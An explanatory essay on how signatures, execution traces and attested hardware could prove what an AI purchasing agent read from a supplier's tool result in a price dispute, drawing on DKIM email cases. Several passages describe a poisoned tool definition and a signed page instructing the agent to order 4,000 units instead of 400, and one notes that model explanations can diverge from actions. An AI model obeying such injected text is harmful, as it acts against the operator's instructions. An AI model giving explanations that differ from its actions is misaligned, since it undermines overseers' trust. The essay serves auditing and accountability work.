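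MCPS gives a judge less evidence of when a passport was revoked. Its revocation list contains the identifiers of all revoked passports but only one time, that of the list's latest change. A judge who consults the list in June learns that the supplier's passport is no longer valid, but not whether it was valid on 8 March. The draft also describes a status check for single passports. The authority's signed answer gives the status and the time of the check, so an answer of "active" from 9 March and one of "revoked" from 10 March would show that the passport was revoked between the two checks. But that evidence exists only if someone made both checks and kept the answers. Sharif requires checks only at the highest trust level, and designed them to help software decide whether to trust a message now.

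### Twenty-two thousand emails

DKIM, a system for signing email, has shown how signatures hold up over years. The sending server signs a message's content and most of its headers, then adds the signature to the headers. The receiving server looks up the sending domain's public key in the DNS, the internet's address system, and uses it to check the signature. Delivery usually takes minutes, but the signature stays with the message in the mailbox, and anyone who has the old public key can repeat the check much later.

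Green's post on Cryptography Engineering gives several examples. In 2016, WikiLeaks published emails stolen from John Podesta, who was running Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, and showed readers whether each email's DKIM signature verified. ProPublica and the Associated Press checked other leaked messages the same way. In 2020, Graham could verify an email from 2015 because people had archived the public key that Google used from 2012 to 2016.

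The Washington Post's *2 experts used email headers to determine veracity* (2022) describes a much larger examination. The newspaper had obtained a portable drive that supposedly held data from a laptop of Hunter Biden, the son of the president at the time. It gave the data to Green and Jake Williams, another security expert, who worked independently. Between them, they verified the signatures on nearly 22,000 of almost 129,000 emails, or about 17 per cent. They could not use signatures to verify the other 107,000 or so.

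The drive itself was poor evidence. According to the newspaper's main report, quoted in emptywheel's *What that Report Purportedly Authenticating the "Hunter Biden" "Laptop" Really Said* (2022), people other than Biden had written files to the drive, and repeated handling had deleted logs that the experts needed. The experts found no clear evidence of tampering, but could not rule it out for most of the contents. The 22,000 emails could still be verified because each had its own signature, which stays valid however many times the message is copied.

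The unsigned material had no such protection, so an expert's findings depended heavily on which copy they received. CBS News reported that a later analysis of a different copy found no sign of tampering and no new files after April 2019, when a repair shop's records say Hunter Biden left the laptop there.

A message can be genuine even if nobody can verify it. *hunter dkim*, a guide to repeating the check on one of the emails, gives two ordinary reasons why many of the others can't be verified: the sender's domain did not sign its mail, or nobody can still find the old public key. A tool provider could cause the second problem by deleting old keys from its website, so the operator should keep a copy of each public key and independent evidence that it belonged to the provider.

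Bloomberg News (2025) met the same limits when it examined thousands of emails to and from the financier Jeffrey Epstein. Its reporters could validate about 45 per cent of the messages from 2013 to 2022, according to its account of its methods, quoted in a post on Hacker News. The share rose from about 20 per cent in 2013 to nearly two-thirds by 2020 as more mail servers adopted DKIM. The reporters also looked at the results of checks that mail servers had recorded in the headers. *How Bloomberg reported on the Epstein emails* (Roush, 2025) quotes them as saying that fewer than 1 per cent of these were failures, and that a manual review of the failures found no foul play. But they did find evidence that someone had deleted some emails, which valid signatures on the remaining messages would not reveal.

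The most important message may be unsigned. One of the most discussed emails on the Biden drive mentioned "the big guy", which people took to mean Joe Biden. That email had no verifiable signature.

The two experts also trusted valid signatures from some senders more than others. Both thought the verified emails from Burisma, a Ukrainian energy company, were probably genuine, but they cautioned that someone who had hacked the company could have forged its signatures. A security company had in fact reported a hack of Burisma before the laptop became public. The experts considered such a forgery much less likely for Google. An independent timestamp showing that a Burisma message was signed before the hack would have removed the doubt about that message, but DKIM does not provide such timestamps.

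### The case against lasting proof

In November 2020, more than a year before his results from the Biden drive appeared, Green argued that nobody should be able to verify old emails in this way. DKIM's designers wanted to stop forgery in transit, so a signature only needs to be reliable for hours, or days at most. Signatures still verify years later because mail companies did nothing to prevent it, although their customers never asked for lasting signatures. As a result, a criminal who guesses someone's password gets the person's old emails and proof that the emails are real. Green argues that this makes stolen email more valuable for blackmail and so encourages theft.

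Green proposes that Google replace its signing keys every few weeks and publish the old private keys. Anyone could then forge an old Gmail message with a valid signature, so the signature would no longer prove that a leaked message was genuine. Spam filtering would still work, because filters only check new messages. Green adds that attackers may already have stolen some of the old keys, in which case keeping them secret helps only those attackers, who can forge messages that everyone else believes.

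Several readers objected in the comments on Cryptography Engineering. One, who claimed to have co-written DKIM, called the lasting proof a nice accident and said companies find it useful in cases like employee misconduct. Another thought it protects people from blackmail with convincing forgeries. A third expected many people to keep believing any message with a valid signature, even after its key became public. Green accepts that proof of authorship can be useful, but answers that people who want it can deliberately sign their messages with software made for that purpose.

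Publishing the key doesn't make an email deniable if the recipient had it timestamped on arrival, because the recipient can later show that the signature existed before the key became public. Green agrees with this technical objection, but he is more concerned about a thief who breaks into a mailbox today and finds years of messages that nobody has timestamped.

His complaint about consent hardly applies to a supplier that chooses to sign its prices so that customers can rely on them. But his proposal shows how easily a supplier could undermine its old signatures. If it published its old private keys, for privacy or to escape a dispute, it could then deny any reply that lacked an independent timestamp. The operator's timestamps would therefore guard against this as well as against a claim that the keys were stolen.

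Signatures could harm privacy when tool results contain medical records or private searches. A thief who copied an operator's archive would also copy the proof that the records are authentic. Sharif warns that signed messages may conflict with privacy rules in some jurisdictions and recommends that operators decide how long to keep them. A provider and its customers could also agree to publish old keys once enough time has passed for any dispute about the results to be over.

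### A contractor's signature, or an accidental one

The supplier may admit the key is safe but deny that it signed the reply itself. Many companies let a content delivery network answer requests for them, often from stored copies. If the network's servers hold the signing key, the supplier can say that its own database contained the value 21.40 and that the network signed an old copy showing 12.40.

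Email has many signatures of this kind because DKIM authenticates a domain, not a person (Chuang 2022, *DKIM Replay Problem Statement and Scenarios*). Bloomberg's reporters compared each validated message's signing domain with the domain in its "From" line, and the two matched in only 55 per cent of cases. The reporters inspected the rest by hand and traced them all to mailing lists and similar services. A judge who checked only that the signature verified would have attributed nearly half of the validated messages to the wrong signer.

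For a tool result, the judge should find out who published the public key and on whose behalf. If the supplier listed the network's key as its own, the supplier chose the network to sign on its behalf. The supplier may have a claim against the network, and the law may or may not hold the supplier to the network's mistake, but the supplier cannot say it had no connection to the signer. The signature then shows what the network sent, but not what the supplier's database contained.

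The situation is quite different if the gateway belongs to the operator. Figuera describes several receipt systems of this sort. In AgentROA, for example, the operator's gateway signs receipts for what the agent does. Such a receipt may include the supplier's price, but the supplier hasn't signed anything.

A program can also sign something that nobody at the company intended to endorse. vpnMentor's *Hackers Exploit Google OAuth for DKIM Verified Phishing Emails* describes how attackers created an app whose name was the text of a phishing message, then gave it access to their own email account. Google automatically sent them a security alert that included the app's name and carried Google's valid DKIM signature. The attackers forwarded the alert, unchanged, to their victims. The signature still verified because it does not cover the delivery address that mail servers use.

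A poorly designed price API could allow a similar trick if it lets customers attach a note to a query and repeats that note in its reply. The operator could attach the note "agreed price: 12.40 euros" and receive a signed reply containing those words. If the signature also covers a hash of the request, the judge can ask for the request and see that the note came from the operator.

If nobody planted the text and the supplier's own software signed the wrong price, the supplier has no good argument against the signature, because it set up the server to sign every reply without a person reading it. The supplier can still ask a court to release it from a mistaken offer, but in doing so it accepts that the offer was its own.

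### What European law presumes

In the European Union, the kind of signature affects who has to produce evidence about these claims. *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), known as eIDAS, calls a company's equivalent of a personal electronic signature an electronic seal. Under Article 35, a court may not refuse a seal as evidence solely because it is electronic or is not "qualified". A qualified seal needs a certificate from an officially approved issuer and an approved signing device. If data carries a qualified seal, the court must presume that the data is intact and that its stated origin is correct. The version in force since May 2024, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 35 Legal effects of electronic seals*, keeps both rules.

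If the supplier had put a qualified seal on the price of 12.40, the court would presume that the supplier issued it. The supplier would need evidence of a theft, and pointing out that thefts happen would not be enough. With an ordinary signature, the court would weigh the evidence without this presumption, and the operator might have to show that the key belonged to the supplier and was reasonably secure.

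A valid signature under RFC 9421 or MCPS is not automatically a qualified seal. MCPS, for instance, lets any organisation run the authority that issues passports. If such an authority carelessly certified an impostor's key, the victim might have little recourse, because Article 13 of the European Union regulation requires anyone claiming damages from a non-qualified trust service provider to prove that it acted intentionally or negligently.

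Even for a qualified seal, the presumption covers only integrity and origin. It doesn't cover whether 12.40 was the right price, or whether the operator's software ever gave that price to a model. The court presumes that nobody has altered a date inside the reply since it was sealed, but the date may already have been wrong because the supplier's clock was wrong or a thief chose it.

### Signed and wrong

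The price may be false even if everyone agrees that the supplier signed 12.40. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2020) noted, about one of the emails from the Biden laptop, that a valid DKIM signature does not prove that the statements in a message are true or who controlled the account that sent it. Similarly, a supplier's server that still uses last month's price table will put a valid signature, with today's date, on last month's price.

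A provider can also sign something malicious. Sharif states that MCPS establishes who wrote a tool or sent a message, not whether the content is safe. The draft's example is a poisoned tool definition, which is a tool description containing hidden instructions for the model. A dishonest server operator can sign such a definition, so Sharif advises developers not to treat a valid signature as evidence that a tool is safe to run. A search server could likewise sign a page with instructions for the purchasing agent to order 4,000 units instead of 400. The signature would help an investigator find out who sent the page, but only after the agent had read it. It might even do harm before then, if the operator's software checked signed results less closely.

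A signature also doesn't help if the provider and the operator collude. They could agree to show the user a price of 21.40 for parts that cost 12.40 and split the difference. The provider's signature on the false price would still be genuine. Figuera accepts that nobody can detect this from a single receipt. He suggests comparing receipts from all the services involved in a transaction, since a real purchase should also have left records elsewhere, such as with a payment company. He does not claim that this comparison gives a cryptographic guarantee, and it fails if the other services never learn the unit price.

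The Washington Post also used evidence beyond signatures. Besides asking whether the experts could verify an email, its reporters looked for outside information that confirmed what it said. They used Swedish government records to confirm emails about an office that Biden had rented, and bank documents from Senate investigators to confirm others about money. For a disputed price, the equivalent would be the supplier's invoices to other customers who ordered 400 units that day.

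## What the model read after the operator's software handled the result

The supplier's signature covers the bytes that left its server, but the model reads only the text that the operator's software makes from those bytes. The agent may therefore have ordered based on the wrong information even if the supplier signed its whole reply, the signature verifies, and everyone agrees that the supplier meant what it sent.

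### A signed reply cut at 4,000 characters

Suppose the supplier's API answers each query with a full data sheet. The sheet for this part is 6,000 characters long, and the supplier signs all of it. The unit price is 12.40 euros for orders from 1,000 units and 21.40 euros for smaller orders. To keep the model's input short, the operator's software passes on only the first 4,000 characters of any result:

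| Characters | Content of the signed sheet | In the model input? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–150 | Part number, unit price 12.40 euros | Yes |
| 151–4,000 | Dimensions, materials, certificates | Yes |
| 4,001–5,199 | Delivery terms | No |
| 5,200–5,330 | "12.40 applies from 1,000 units. Smaller orders: 21.40." | No |
| 5,331–6,000 | Warranty | No |

The model reads a price of 12.40 with no condition, so it orders 400 units for 4,960 euros. The supplier invoices 8,560 euros, in line with its data sheet.

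The model never saw the condition because a length limit in the operator's software cut it off. The operator still has the full sheet, so a judge can verify that the supplier stated the condition. If the judge also assumed that the model read the whole sheet, the agent would seem to have ignored a plain condition. Switching to a better model would not fix the problem.

The supplier's signature can't show this. It doesn't verify on the 4,000 characters alone, because the supplier signed all 6,000. Nothing in the signed text mentions the operator's limit. The signature would also be just as valid if the model had read the condition and the operator falsely claimed that the software had cut it off, perhaps to blame whoever wrote the software.

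A supplier can make such accidents less likely by putting the minimum quantity next to the price, or by returning only the price for the requested quantity. Splitting the sheet into two signed pages would not be enough, because the agent might never request the second page, which would contain the condition. Each page should at least give the total number of pages.

### What agent software does to a result

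Current agent software often shortens results. ToolRegistry's *Result Size Management* describes a library that truncates results above a limit in characters or tokens. The library adds a header with the original size, so a model reading the data sheet would learn that some of it was missing. It stores the full result only if the operator turns this on. It also prunes JSON results, so the text that reaches the model may not be a continuous excerpt from what the supplier signed.

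Other software withholds a long result altogether. Xpoz, a company that offers social media data through MCP, gives an example in *How to increase the default token limit in Claude Code*. Its server returned 25,013 tokens to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which refused the response and reported an error because its limit was 25,000. In a dispute over such a call, the provider could produce a signed, successful result while the operator truthfully said that its agent had received an error. Users can raise the limit, so an investigator can't determine what the model read just from knowing which program ran.

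How the software handles one result can also depend on the others. TrueFoundry, a vendor of agent software, gives an example in its documentation in which the software moves results to disk, largest first, until the rest total less than 6,000 tokens. The model gets only a preview of each result on disk, but can open the file if it needs more. A signed data sheet could therefore reach the model whole if it arrives alone, but only as a preview if it arrives with several other results.

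A saved file is useful only if the agent can read it. A reply in the Cursor code editor's forum thread *MCP file-read tool endlessly chains temp files for large outputs* acknowledges that MCP output over 100,000 characters had become "a dead end" because the built-in file reader couldn't handle it.

The operator's software may later remove a result that reached the model in full. LangChain's *Class ClearToolUsesEdit* documents a feature that clears older tool results from long conversations. In its example, once the conversation reaches 100,000 tokens, the feature keeps the three most recent results and replaces the others with "[cleared]". If the agent checked the price early and then made three other calls, it could place the order without the price sheet in its input, relying on whatever it had written about the price earlier.

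Operators have good reasons to clear old tool results. Anthropic reported that doing so cut token use by 84 per cent in its own test with 100-turn web searches, and let agents finish tasks that would otherwise have failed because the context window was full.

Software may summarise a conversation as well. LiteLLM is a proxy, a program that passes requests from the operator's software to a model host. According to LiteLLM's *Claude Code*, the proxy can clear old tool results or summarise the history on the way. A summary might keep "unit price 12.40" but lose the condition. The documentation adds that earlier versions skipped the requested edit without warning on one route through the proxy. An investigator would therefore need to know the operator's settings, the proxy's version and the route the request took.

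Security filters can also change results. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies a program that scans each result for hidden instructions, passwords and personal data, then blocks the result, sanitises it or only logs the finding. If the program removed a salesperson's phone number from the data sheet, perhaps to protect their privacy, the model would read a text that the supplier never signed.

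The software could also reuse a stored result. If it gave the model the morning's reply at noon, the model would read a genuine price that the supplier might have changed since. Prefix caching, which inDepth.dev covers in an overview of ways to assemble a model's input, is different because it reuses the computation for an unchanged beginning of the input, so the text stays the same. Reordering results can also mislead the model. If the software swapped the replies about 1,000 and 400 units, the model would read two genuine prices next to the wrong quantities.

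The software finally merges the tool's results with its instructions and the rest of the conversation. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, points out that tool definitions and the user's context are indistinguishable sequences of tokens inside a model. Signed and unsigned text are indistinguishable in the same way. Unless the software marks where the tool provider's text begins and ends, the model has no reliable way to identify it.

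### Linking a signed result to the model input

To prove what the model read, an investigator needs:

1. A proved result, such as the data sheet with the supplier's signature.
2. A fixed and published handling step, meaning the program that processed the result, with its settings, so that anyone can run it again.
3. A commitment to the model input, meaning a hash of the exact input that the operator could not have replaced later.

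In the example, the investigator verifies the signature on all 6,000 characters and runs the published program on them. The program returns the first 4,000, and the investigator checks that the model input contains exactly this text. The investigator then hashes the input and compares the hash with the commitment.

Without a proved result, the operator could invent the data sheet. If the handling step were not fixed in advance, the operator could wait for a dispute and then choose between a program that cuts the sheet and one that doesn't. Without the commitment, the operator could present an input that the model never received.

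A single hash over the whole input forces the operator to disclose the entire conversation, which may include other people's data. With a hash tree, the operator could reveal only the piece with the price. But the rest of the input may have affected how the model interpreted the price. If the operator's instructions said "the supplier's list prices apply from 1,000 units", the input included that condition, but the piece with the price wouldn't show it.

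### How VET joins the links

Grigor and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, propose a way to make these connections. Their framework, VET (Verifiable Execution Traces), starts with a public description of the agent called an Agent Identity Document. The document lists the model and each tool, and states how to verify calls to them. Its hash is the agent's identifier, so an operator that changes the description creates a different agent.

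For each service the agent reaches over the web, the document also contains the hashes of two functions. Inject turns the agent's text into a web request, and Parse turns the server's response back into text. Both must be deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. An investigator who has the code can check it against the published hashes and run it.

The agent needs a proof for every call, including the calls to the model. For a tool *t*, the proof must show that *r* = tool_t(*x*), so that the result *r* really answers the query *x*. For the model, it must show that (*y*, *T*) = Core(*h*), so that the text *y* and the tool calls *T* really are its answer to the transcript *h*. A verifier checks a run in these steps:

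1. Check each proof that a named server gave this response to this request.
2. Check that Inject produces each request from the agent's text, and that Parse produces the recorded text from each response.
3. Check that the transcript is consistent, so that the price returned by the tool is in the transcript behind the next request to the model.
4. Check that the disputed output, such as the order, appears in the run.

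The framework accepts different kinds of proof for different calls. The price query could use a supplier's signature that covers both request and response. For calls to the model, Grigor and colleagues use notarised connections, in which a third party helps hold the encryption keys, because the model host does not have to change anything.

Suppose Parse keeps only the first 4,000 characters of the data sheet. Every check succeeds, because the software did what its published description said. But an investigator can run Parse on the signed sheet and see that it removes the condition. VET would not have prevented the mistaken order, but it would show that the model lacked the condition. If the operator had instead passed on all 6,000 characters and later blamed a limit, VET would expose the false excuse, because the published Parse function would have no such limit.

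This works only if the hashes cover everything that affects the result. If Parse read its length limit from a setting outside the hashed code, an operator could change the limit without changing the agent's identifier. Summaries by a second model are harder to include because the model may summarize the same text differently each time. The operator would have to list the second model as another component and prove that call too.

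VET's composition theorem states when separate proofs add up to a proof about the whole run. Each kind of proof has to be complete, so that honest calls always pass, and sound, so that a false call passes only with negligible probability. The combined proof is then complete and sound against this set of attackers:

Adv_A = Adv_Core ∩ ⋂ Adv_t

Adv_Core is the set of attackers that the proof of the model call withstands, and each Adv_t is the set that the proof for tool t withstands. The combined proof is guaranteed only against attackers in all of these sets.

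To prove soundness, suppose a verifier accepts an order that no genuine run of the agent produced. The transcript is consistent, so at least one call in it must be false, and someone must have forged the proof of that call. If a run has *n* proofs and an attacker can forge each with probability at most ε, the chance that any of them is forged is at most *n*ε, which stays negligible for a run of limited length.

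Grigor and colleagues built a trading agent, VeriTrade, that fetches market data through a proxy in attested hardware and calls its model over notarised connections. Someone who compromised the hardware could give the agent a false market price, and the proof of the model call, although genuine, would not reveal that the price was false.

The theorem also depends on honest services, which for the model host means actually running the named model on the request it receives. A notarised connection shows what text went to the host and what came back, but not what the host did in between. Grigor and colleagues leave collusion between an operator and an outside service out of scope.

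VET does not stop an operator from hiding runs either. A model can answer differently each time, so an operator could run the agent ten times and present the run it likes best. VET treats an output as authentic if some valid run produced it, so all ten would pass. The operator could also present an old run as a new one, because VET does not yet guarantee freshness. Grigor and colleagues suggest adding trusted timestamps or public random values.

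In the price dispute, the operator could reduce both problems by attaching the hash of the model input to the order. Before anyone knew there would be a dispute, the supplier would then already have evidence of which run led to the order. The hash would not reveal earlier runs that ended without an order.

### Putting the software in attested hardware

Attested hardware offers another way to establish which code handled the result. The processor isolates a program, encrypts its memory, and signs a statement containing a hash of the code it loaded, called a measurement. Anyone can check the statement with the chip maker's public keys and compare the measurement with a hash of the published code.

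An operator could run all of its own software this way, from the connection to the supplier through to the finished model input. The program would hash the supplier's reply and the text it gave to the model, then sign both hashes with a key that never left the hardware. An investigator could read the code and see that it cut results at 4,000 characters. Unlike VET's Inject and Parse, the code would not have to be deterministic, because hardware attestation identifies the program that ran and nobody needs to rerun it.

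The model could run in attested hardware too. Grigor and colleagues report that the latest such processors can run state-of-the-art language models, and they estimate that local programs take 1 to 1.3 times as long as without the protection. A mathematical proof that a model computed its output would remove the need to trust the hardware, but it would take roughly 100 to 10,000 times as much computation. Grigor and colleagues cite a time of about 15 seconds for a proof about LeNet-5, an image-recognition network with only 61,000 parameters.

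If the operator uses a model over the internet, the model host would have to install the hardware and publish its statements. Grigor and colleagues consider such changes typically infeasible for large services.

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a 2026 specification for records made with attested hardware. The company OPAQUE introduced it in June and contributed it to the Linux Foundation in August. According to the Linux Foundation (2026), OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. Infosecurity Magazine quotes OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, as saying that with general adoption of TRACE, people can "prove what [AI agents] actually did".

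The records contain much less than one would need to settle a dispute about a price. The sample record in AgenTrust's *TRACE v0.1*, the project's own description, contains the model's name, a hash of its weights, the measurement of the software, a hash of the policy in force, and a transcript of tool calls. The transcript is only a hash and the number of calls (three).

The sample names a model from Anthropic. An operator's processor can't measure the weights of a model hosted on someone else's machines. The operator could only copy the hash of the weights from a statement by the host, so the record would be no more reliable on this point than the host.

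TRACE's reference software is a gateway between the agent and its tools. AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* explains that the gateway measures its code, policy and configuration before it handles any calls. It then checks each call against the policy and allows it, blocks it or redacts part of it. Each transcript entry gives the tool's name, the class of data and the decision. A judge reading an entry would learn that the agent called the supplier's price tool and that the policy allowed the call, but wouldn't learn the price.

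Siddique (2026), an executive at OPAQUE, writes in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* that a record today covers only what happens at the gateway, and that extending the evidence to the tool server's own response is future work. Even with that extension, the gateway would hand the data sheet to the operator's ordinary software, which could cut it at 4,000 characters without leaving a trace in the record. For the evidence to cover that step, the operator would have to move that software into attested hardware as well.

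When the gateway runs without special hardware, it still signs its records, but the operator controls the machine and can forge them. AgenTrust warns that anyone with a software signing key can reconstruct a valid log after the fact. A judge should therefore check each record for a genuine statement from the processor as well as a valid signature.

People have broken attested hardware too. Siddique cites TEE.fail, an attack that extracted attestation signing keys from fully updated systems with AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, two common forms of this protection. The attackers used a device costing less than $1,000, placed between the processor and its memory. Someone with such a key can sign a false statement that a machine ran any program they choose.

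Siddique notes that attestation is designed for cases where the attacker can't physically handle the machine. An operator that keeps the server in its own office can handle it, and the operator is the party whose honesty is in question. The attestation is better evidence if the operator rents the server from a cloud company, because the operator would then need that company's help to attach anything to the memory. The judge should ask the cloud company to confirm that the machine was in its data centre.

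Attestation doesn't remove the need for good records either. Zhou argues that nobody can audit a system of agents in attested hardware unless it also keeps records that reveal tampering. A measurement can show that the operator ran the published program on Tuesday, but not which of that day's hundred inputs led to the order, unless the program recorded them.

### A signature by the model host

A simpler way to fix the model input is for the model host to sign it, since the host handles the input last. For each answer, the host could compute:

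σ = Sign(host's private key, Hash(model input) ‖ Hash(output) ‖ model name ‖ time)

The symbol ‖ means the host joins the values into one message. An operator that kept the input could later show it to a judge, who would hash it and check σ with the host's public key. The operator could no longer swap in a different input without the host's help.

The host's signature wouldn't show where the price came from. An operator could write 12.40 into a fake tool result, send it to the model, and get a valid signature on the input. With the supplier's signature as well, an investigator could establish both what the supplier sent and what the model received. If the operator also published its handling code in advance, the investigator could run it to check that the first led to the second. This would give much the same evidence as VET's proofs, with ordinary signatures in place of notarised connections.

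The host has to sign the input that the model read, which may differ from the request that the host received. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that operators can turn on to have Anthropic's servers remove the oldest tool results and replace each one with a notice that it was removed. If the data sheet were removed this way, the operator's copy of the request would still include it. If the host signed only the hash of that request, a judge could wrongly conclude that the model had read the sheet. If the host signed the hash of the edited input instead, the operator would need a copy of the edited text or exact rules for reproducing it.

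Some model APIs already return signatures, such as the one Anthropic's API attaches to its models' reasoning, but these don't help an outside investigator. Only the vendor needs to check them, when a client sends the reasoning back, so the vendor has no need to give outsiders a key or tell them exactly which data the signature covers. Outsiders can't verify the signature without both.

A judge could still ask the vendor to check a stored piece of reasoning. If the vendor confirmed reasoning that included "the sheet gives 12.40 and states no minimum order", this would be useful evidence about what the model had read. But it would depend on the vendor's cooperation and honesty. Also, the signature covers text that the model wrote, not the tool result in its input, and a model can misquote a result.

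To make this evidence available to everyone, the vendor would have to publish a key and a format, and include the hash of the input in what it signs. This would create lasting evidence about its customers' conversations and its own mistakes, which the vendor might not want.

Even a public signature is only as reliable as the host. The host could run a cheaper model than the one it names, or sign an input that it never gave to any model. Samar Ansari's *Beyond Training* considers the threat of a deployer that lies about which model it runs. It finds none of its twenty ways to monitor, verify or control the use of AI adequate against a state with high technical capability that runs the model itself. A small purchasing dispute doesn't involve such an opponent, but the operator and the model host may be the same company. The host's signature is then the operator's own statement. It would prevent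 the company from changing its account later, but it wouldn't show that the account was true when signed.

### Text that the model received but did not use

Even if all of this works and proves that the model's input contained the full 6,000 characters, the model may have overlooked the condition at character 5,200. Anthropic warns in a post about running tools through code that models may be more likely to make mistakes when they copy data from large documents between tool calls. Proof of the input would rule out the software that handled the data sheet as the cause, but it wouldn't explain the order.

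In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) show how easily a wrong claim can come with a correct record of its sources. They use receipts that connect each claim in an agent's answer to an exact passage in a source and to the log of the run that produced the claim. They assume that the software recording the run is honest. Their checks caught 1,275 of 1,280 attacks that swapped parts between records, such as attaching a claim to evidence from another run.

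Hu and colleagues use a separate test for whether the passage supports the claim, since the other checks don't establish this. Its simplest form accepts a claim if at least half of its distinct words also appear in the passage, ignoring single-character words. Suppose an agent claims "The unit price for 400 units is 12.40 euros" and cites "The unit price for 1,000 units is 12.40 euros". The test treats 12 and 40 as separate words, so nine of the claim's ten words match. It would accept the claim, although the passage gives the price for a different quantity.

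Hu and colleagues demonstrate this weakness themselves. Their checks rejected all 144 records with a structural change, such as a wrong hash or a missing passage. But the word test accepted all 16 claims they had designed to fool it. In another set of 20 examples, it accepted 8 of the 11 unsupported claims. A stricter version that also checks for conflicting numbers, names and statements accepted none of those 11. On a larger set of 384 claims and passages, which people judged independently, a similarly strict test still accepted about 7 per cent of the unsupported claims.

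A passage can also support a claim without being the reason the model made it. Suppose the supplier's reply gives a price of 12.40, and the input also contains an old message in which the user wrote "we usually pay 12.40". The order would be the same whichever one the model relied on. If it relied on the user's message, it would have ordered at 12.40 even if the supplier had quoted 21.40.

Asking the model for its reasons doesn't settle this. Hu and colleagues point to earlier research in which models' explanations diverged from the actions they were supposed to explain. An investigator could instead rerun the model with the supplier's price changed and see whether the order changes. How much one run can show depends on the model, since Zhou found that the consistency of repeated answers varied 5.8-fold across nine models.

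## How many providers sign, and what a missing signature means

Most of the evidence described so far starts from a reply the supplier signed. If the supplier signs nothing, the operator can show the judge only an unsigned reply with a price of 12.40. Whether the missing signature counts against the supplier, the operator or nobody depends on how often suppliers sign.

### Signing in current practice

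MCP still has no standard way to sign a result. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists what the July 2026 version added, removed and deprecated, and none of the changes concerns signatures on results. Servers should now identify themselves in every result, but only in plain text that an operator could write just as easily. No title on Model Context Protocol's list of proposals mentions signing. The project plans its next version for 30 March 2027, according to the Model Context Protocol Blog, so the core protocol is unlikely to include signatures before then. Servers also deliver their tool descriptions unsigned, according to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems.

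A provider can sign its results without waiting for MCP to add support for signatures, because MCP results have a `_meta` field for additional data. Vouched's *Audit trails* describes software that wraps an MCP server and adds a signed proof to this field in every response. Clients that don't expect the proof can ignore it, but they may also discard it.

Payment companies are a partial exception to the lack of signing. They commonly authenticate the notifications they send to shops, but many, including Stripe, use HMAC with a key that the shop also holds, so the shop could forge a notification. Some blockchain price feeds carry public-key signatures, because software run by strangers has to be able to check the prices.

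Figuera states that no services had adopted Sello in 2026. This figure covers only his own design, which was new at the time, not signing in general. MCP's developer kits, by contrast, are downloaded more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

Several people have submitted designs for agent receipts to the IETF as Internet-Drafts. Anyone can submit one, and it expires within six months unless the author renews it. One draft, *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (2026), is by Farley, who works at the company ScopeBlind. The IETF lists it as an individual draft with no recorded consensus, and it carries the standard notice that it should be cited only as "work in progress". Another draft, AgentROA, comes from the company Nivalto. Even if tool providers' customers adopted both designs, the providers would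 usually sign nothing, because a proxy between agent and server signs Farley's records and the operator's gateway signs AgentROA's. An IETF working group, SCITT, standardises signed statements in transparency logs, but Figuera found no current SCITT draft that covers agents' tool calls.

### Why a supplier might not bother

Figuera writes that in 2026 services "wouldn't" issue his receipts, because no regulator, business partner or user demands them.

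The computing power needed for signing is not much of an obstacle. At the speed Figuera measured, issuing receipts for 1,000 calls a second would take less than half of one processor core.

Liability is a better reason for a supplier to refuse to sign. If its price table contains a typing error, a signed reply gives the operator proof, which it can keep for years, of what the server sent, while the supplier could dispute an unsigned one. The supplier's lawyers may reasonably object to producing evidence that would mainly be used against the company.

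A provider that signs must also protect its private keys, announce thefts promptly and keep old public keys available for as long as a dispute might arise. Some MCP servers may not last that long. *Exposed by Design* (2026) describes four scans in July 2026 that together confirmed about 640 active servers, a small fraction of the more than 21,000 MCP-related endpoints estimated in May. One scan confirmed 464 servers, and a scan three days later did not find 193 of them (41.6 per cent). Some may have been only temporarily offline, or the later scan may have missed them. But a provider that permanently shuts down its server may well remove its public key too.

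A provider may also worry about what its signatures reveal. Sello encrypts the contents of each receipt, but the public log shows which service's key signed it. A competitor could estimate how many price queries a supplier answers by counting the supplier's receipts.

In return, the supplier gets some protection against invented replies. An operator can't sign with the supplier's key, so a supplier that signs everything can ask why the operator's reply of 12.40 has no signature. If a public log also received the hash of a reply with 21.40 before the agent placed its order, the supplier can't have made up that reply after the dispute began.

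This protection is worth little to a supplier that nobody accuses, so customers may have to push for signatures. A large buyer could require signed prices in its contracts, and an insurer could require them before covering losses caused by an agent. Figuera suggests that the law could require receipts, or that payment systems for agents could settle only with services that issue them. He also thinks such services might charge more, but only if customers understand receipts well enough to pay for them.

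### How much an unsigned reply shows

Suppose honest providers sign a share *h* of their results and dishonest providers sign none. A result from an honest provider then lacks a signature with probability 1 − *h*, and a result from a dishonest one always does. The missing signature therefore multiplies the odds that the provider is dishonest by

1 / (1 − *h*)

The last column of this table assumes that the judge saw a 1 per cent chance of dishonesty before noticing that the signature was missing:

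| Honest results with a signature | Factor | Chance of dishonesty afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.02% |
| 50% | 2 | 2.0% |
| 80% | 5 | 4.8% |
| 95% | 20 | 16.8% |
| 99% | 100 | 50.3% |

If only 2 per cent of providers sign, a missing signature is almost no evidence of dishonesty. If 95 per cent sign, it's a good reason to investigate, but the provider is still probably honest, and the judge would need other grounds for suspicion. For example, if complaints from other customers had already raised the chance of dishonesty to 30 per cent, a missing signature that multiplied the odds by 5 would raise it to 68 per cent.

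For email, the factor rose as signing spread. If forgers could never produce a valid signature, the shares of the Epstein emails that Bloomberg's reporters could validate would give a factor of 1.25 for a message from 2013 and nearly 3 for one from 2020.

Collecting more unsigned replies from the same provider doesn't help much. A hundred independent factors of 1.02 would multiply to about 7.5, but the replies aren't independent. If the provider never installed signing software, all hundred will be unsigned for that same innocent reason.

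The calculation also assumes that dishonest providers never sign. If they sign a share *d* of their results, the factor becomes (1 − *d*) / (1 − *h*). If honest providers sign 95 per cent of their results and dishonest ones sign 90 per cent, the factor falls from 20 to 2.

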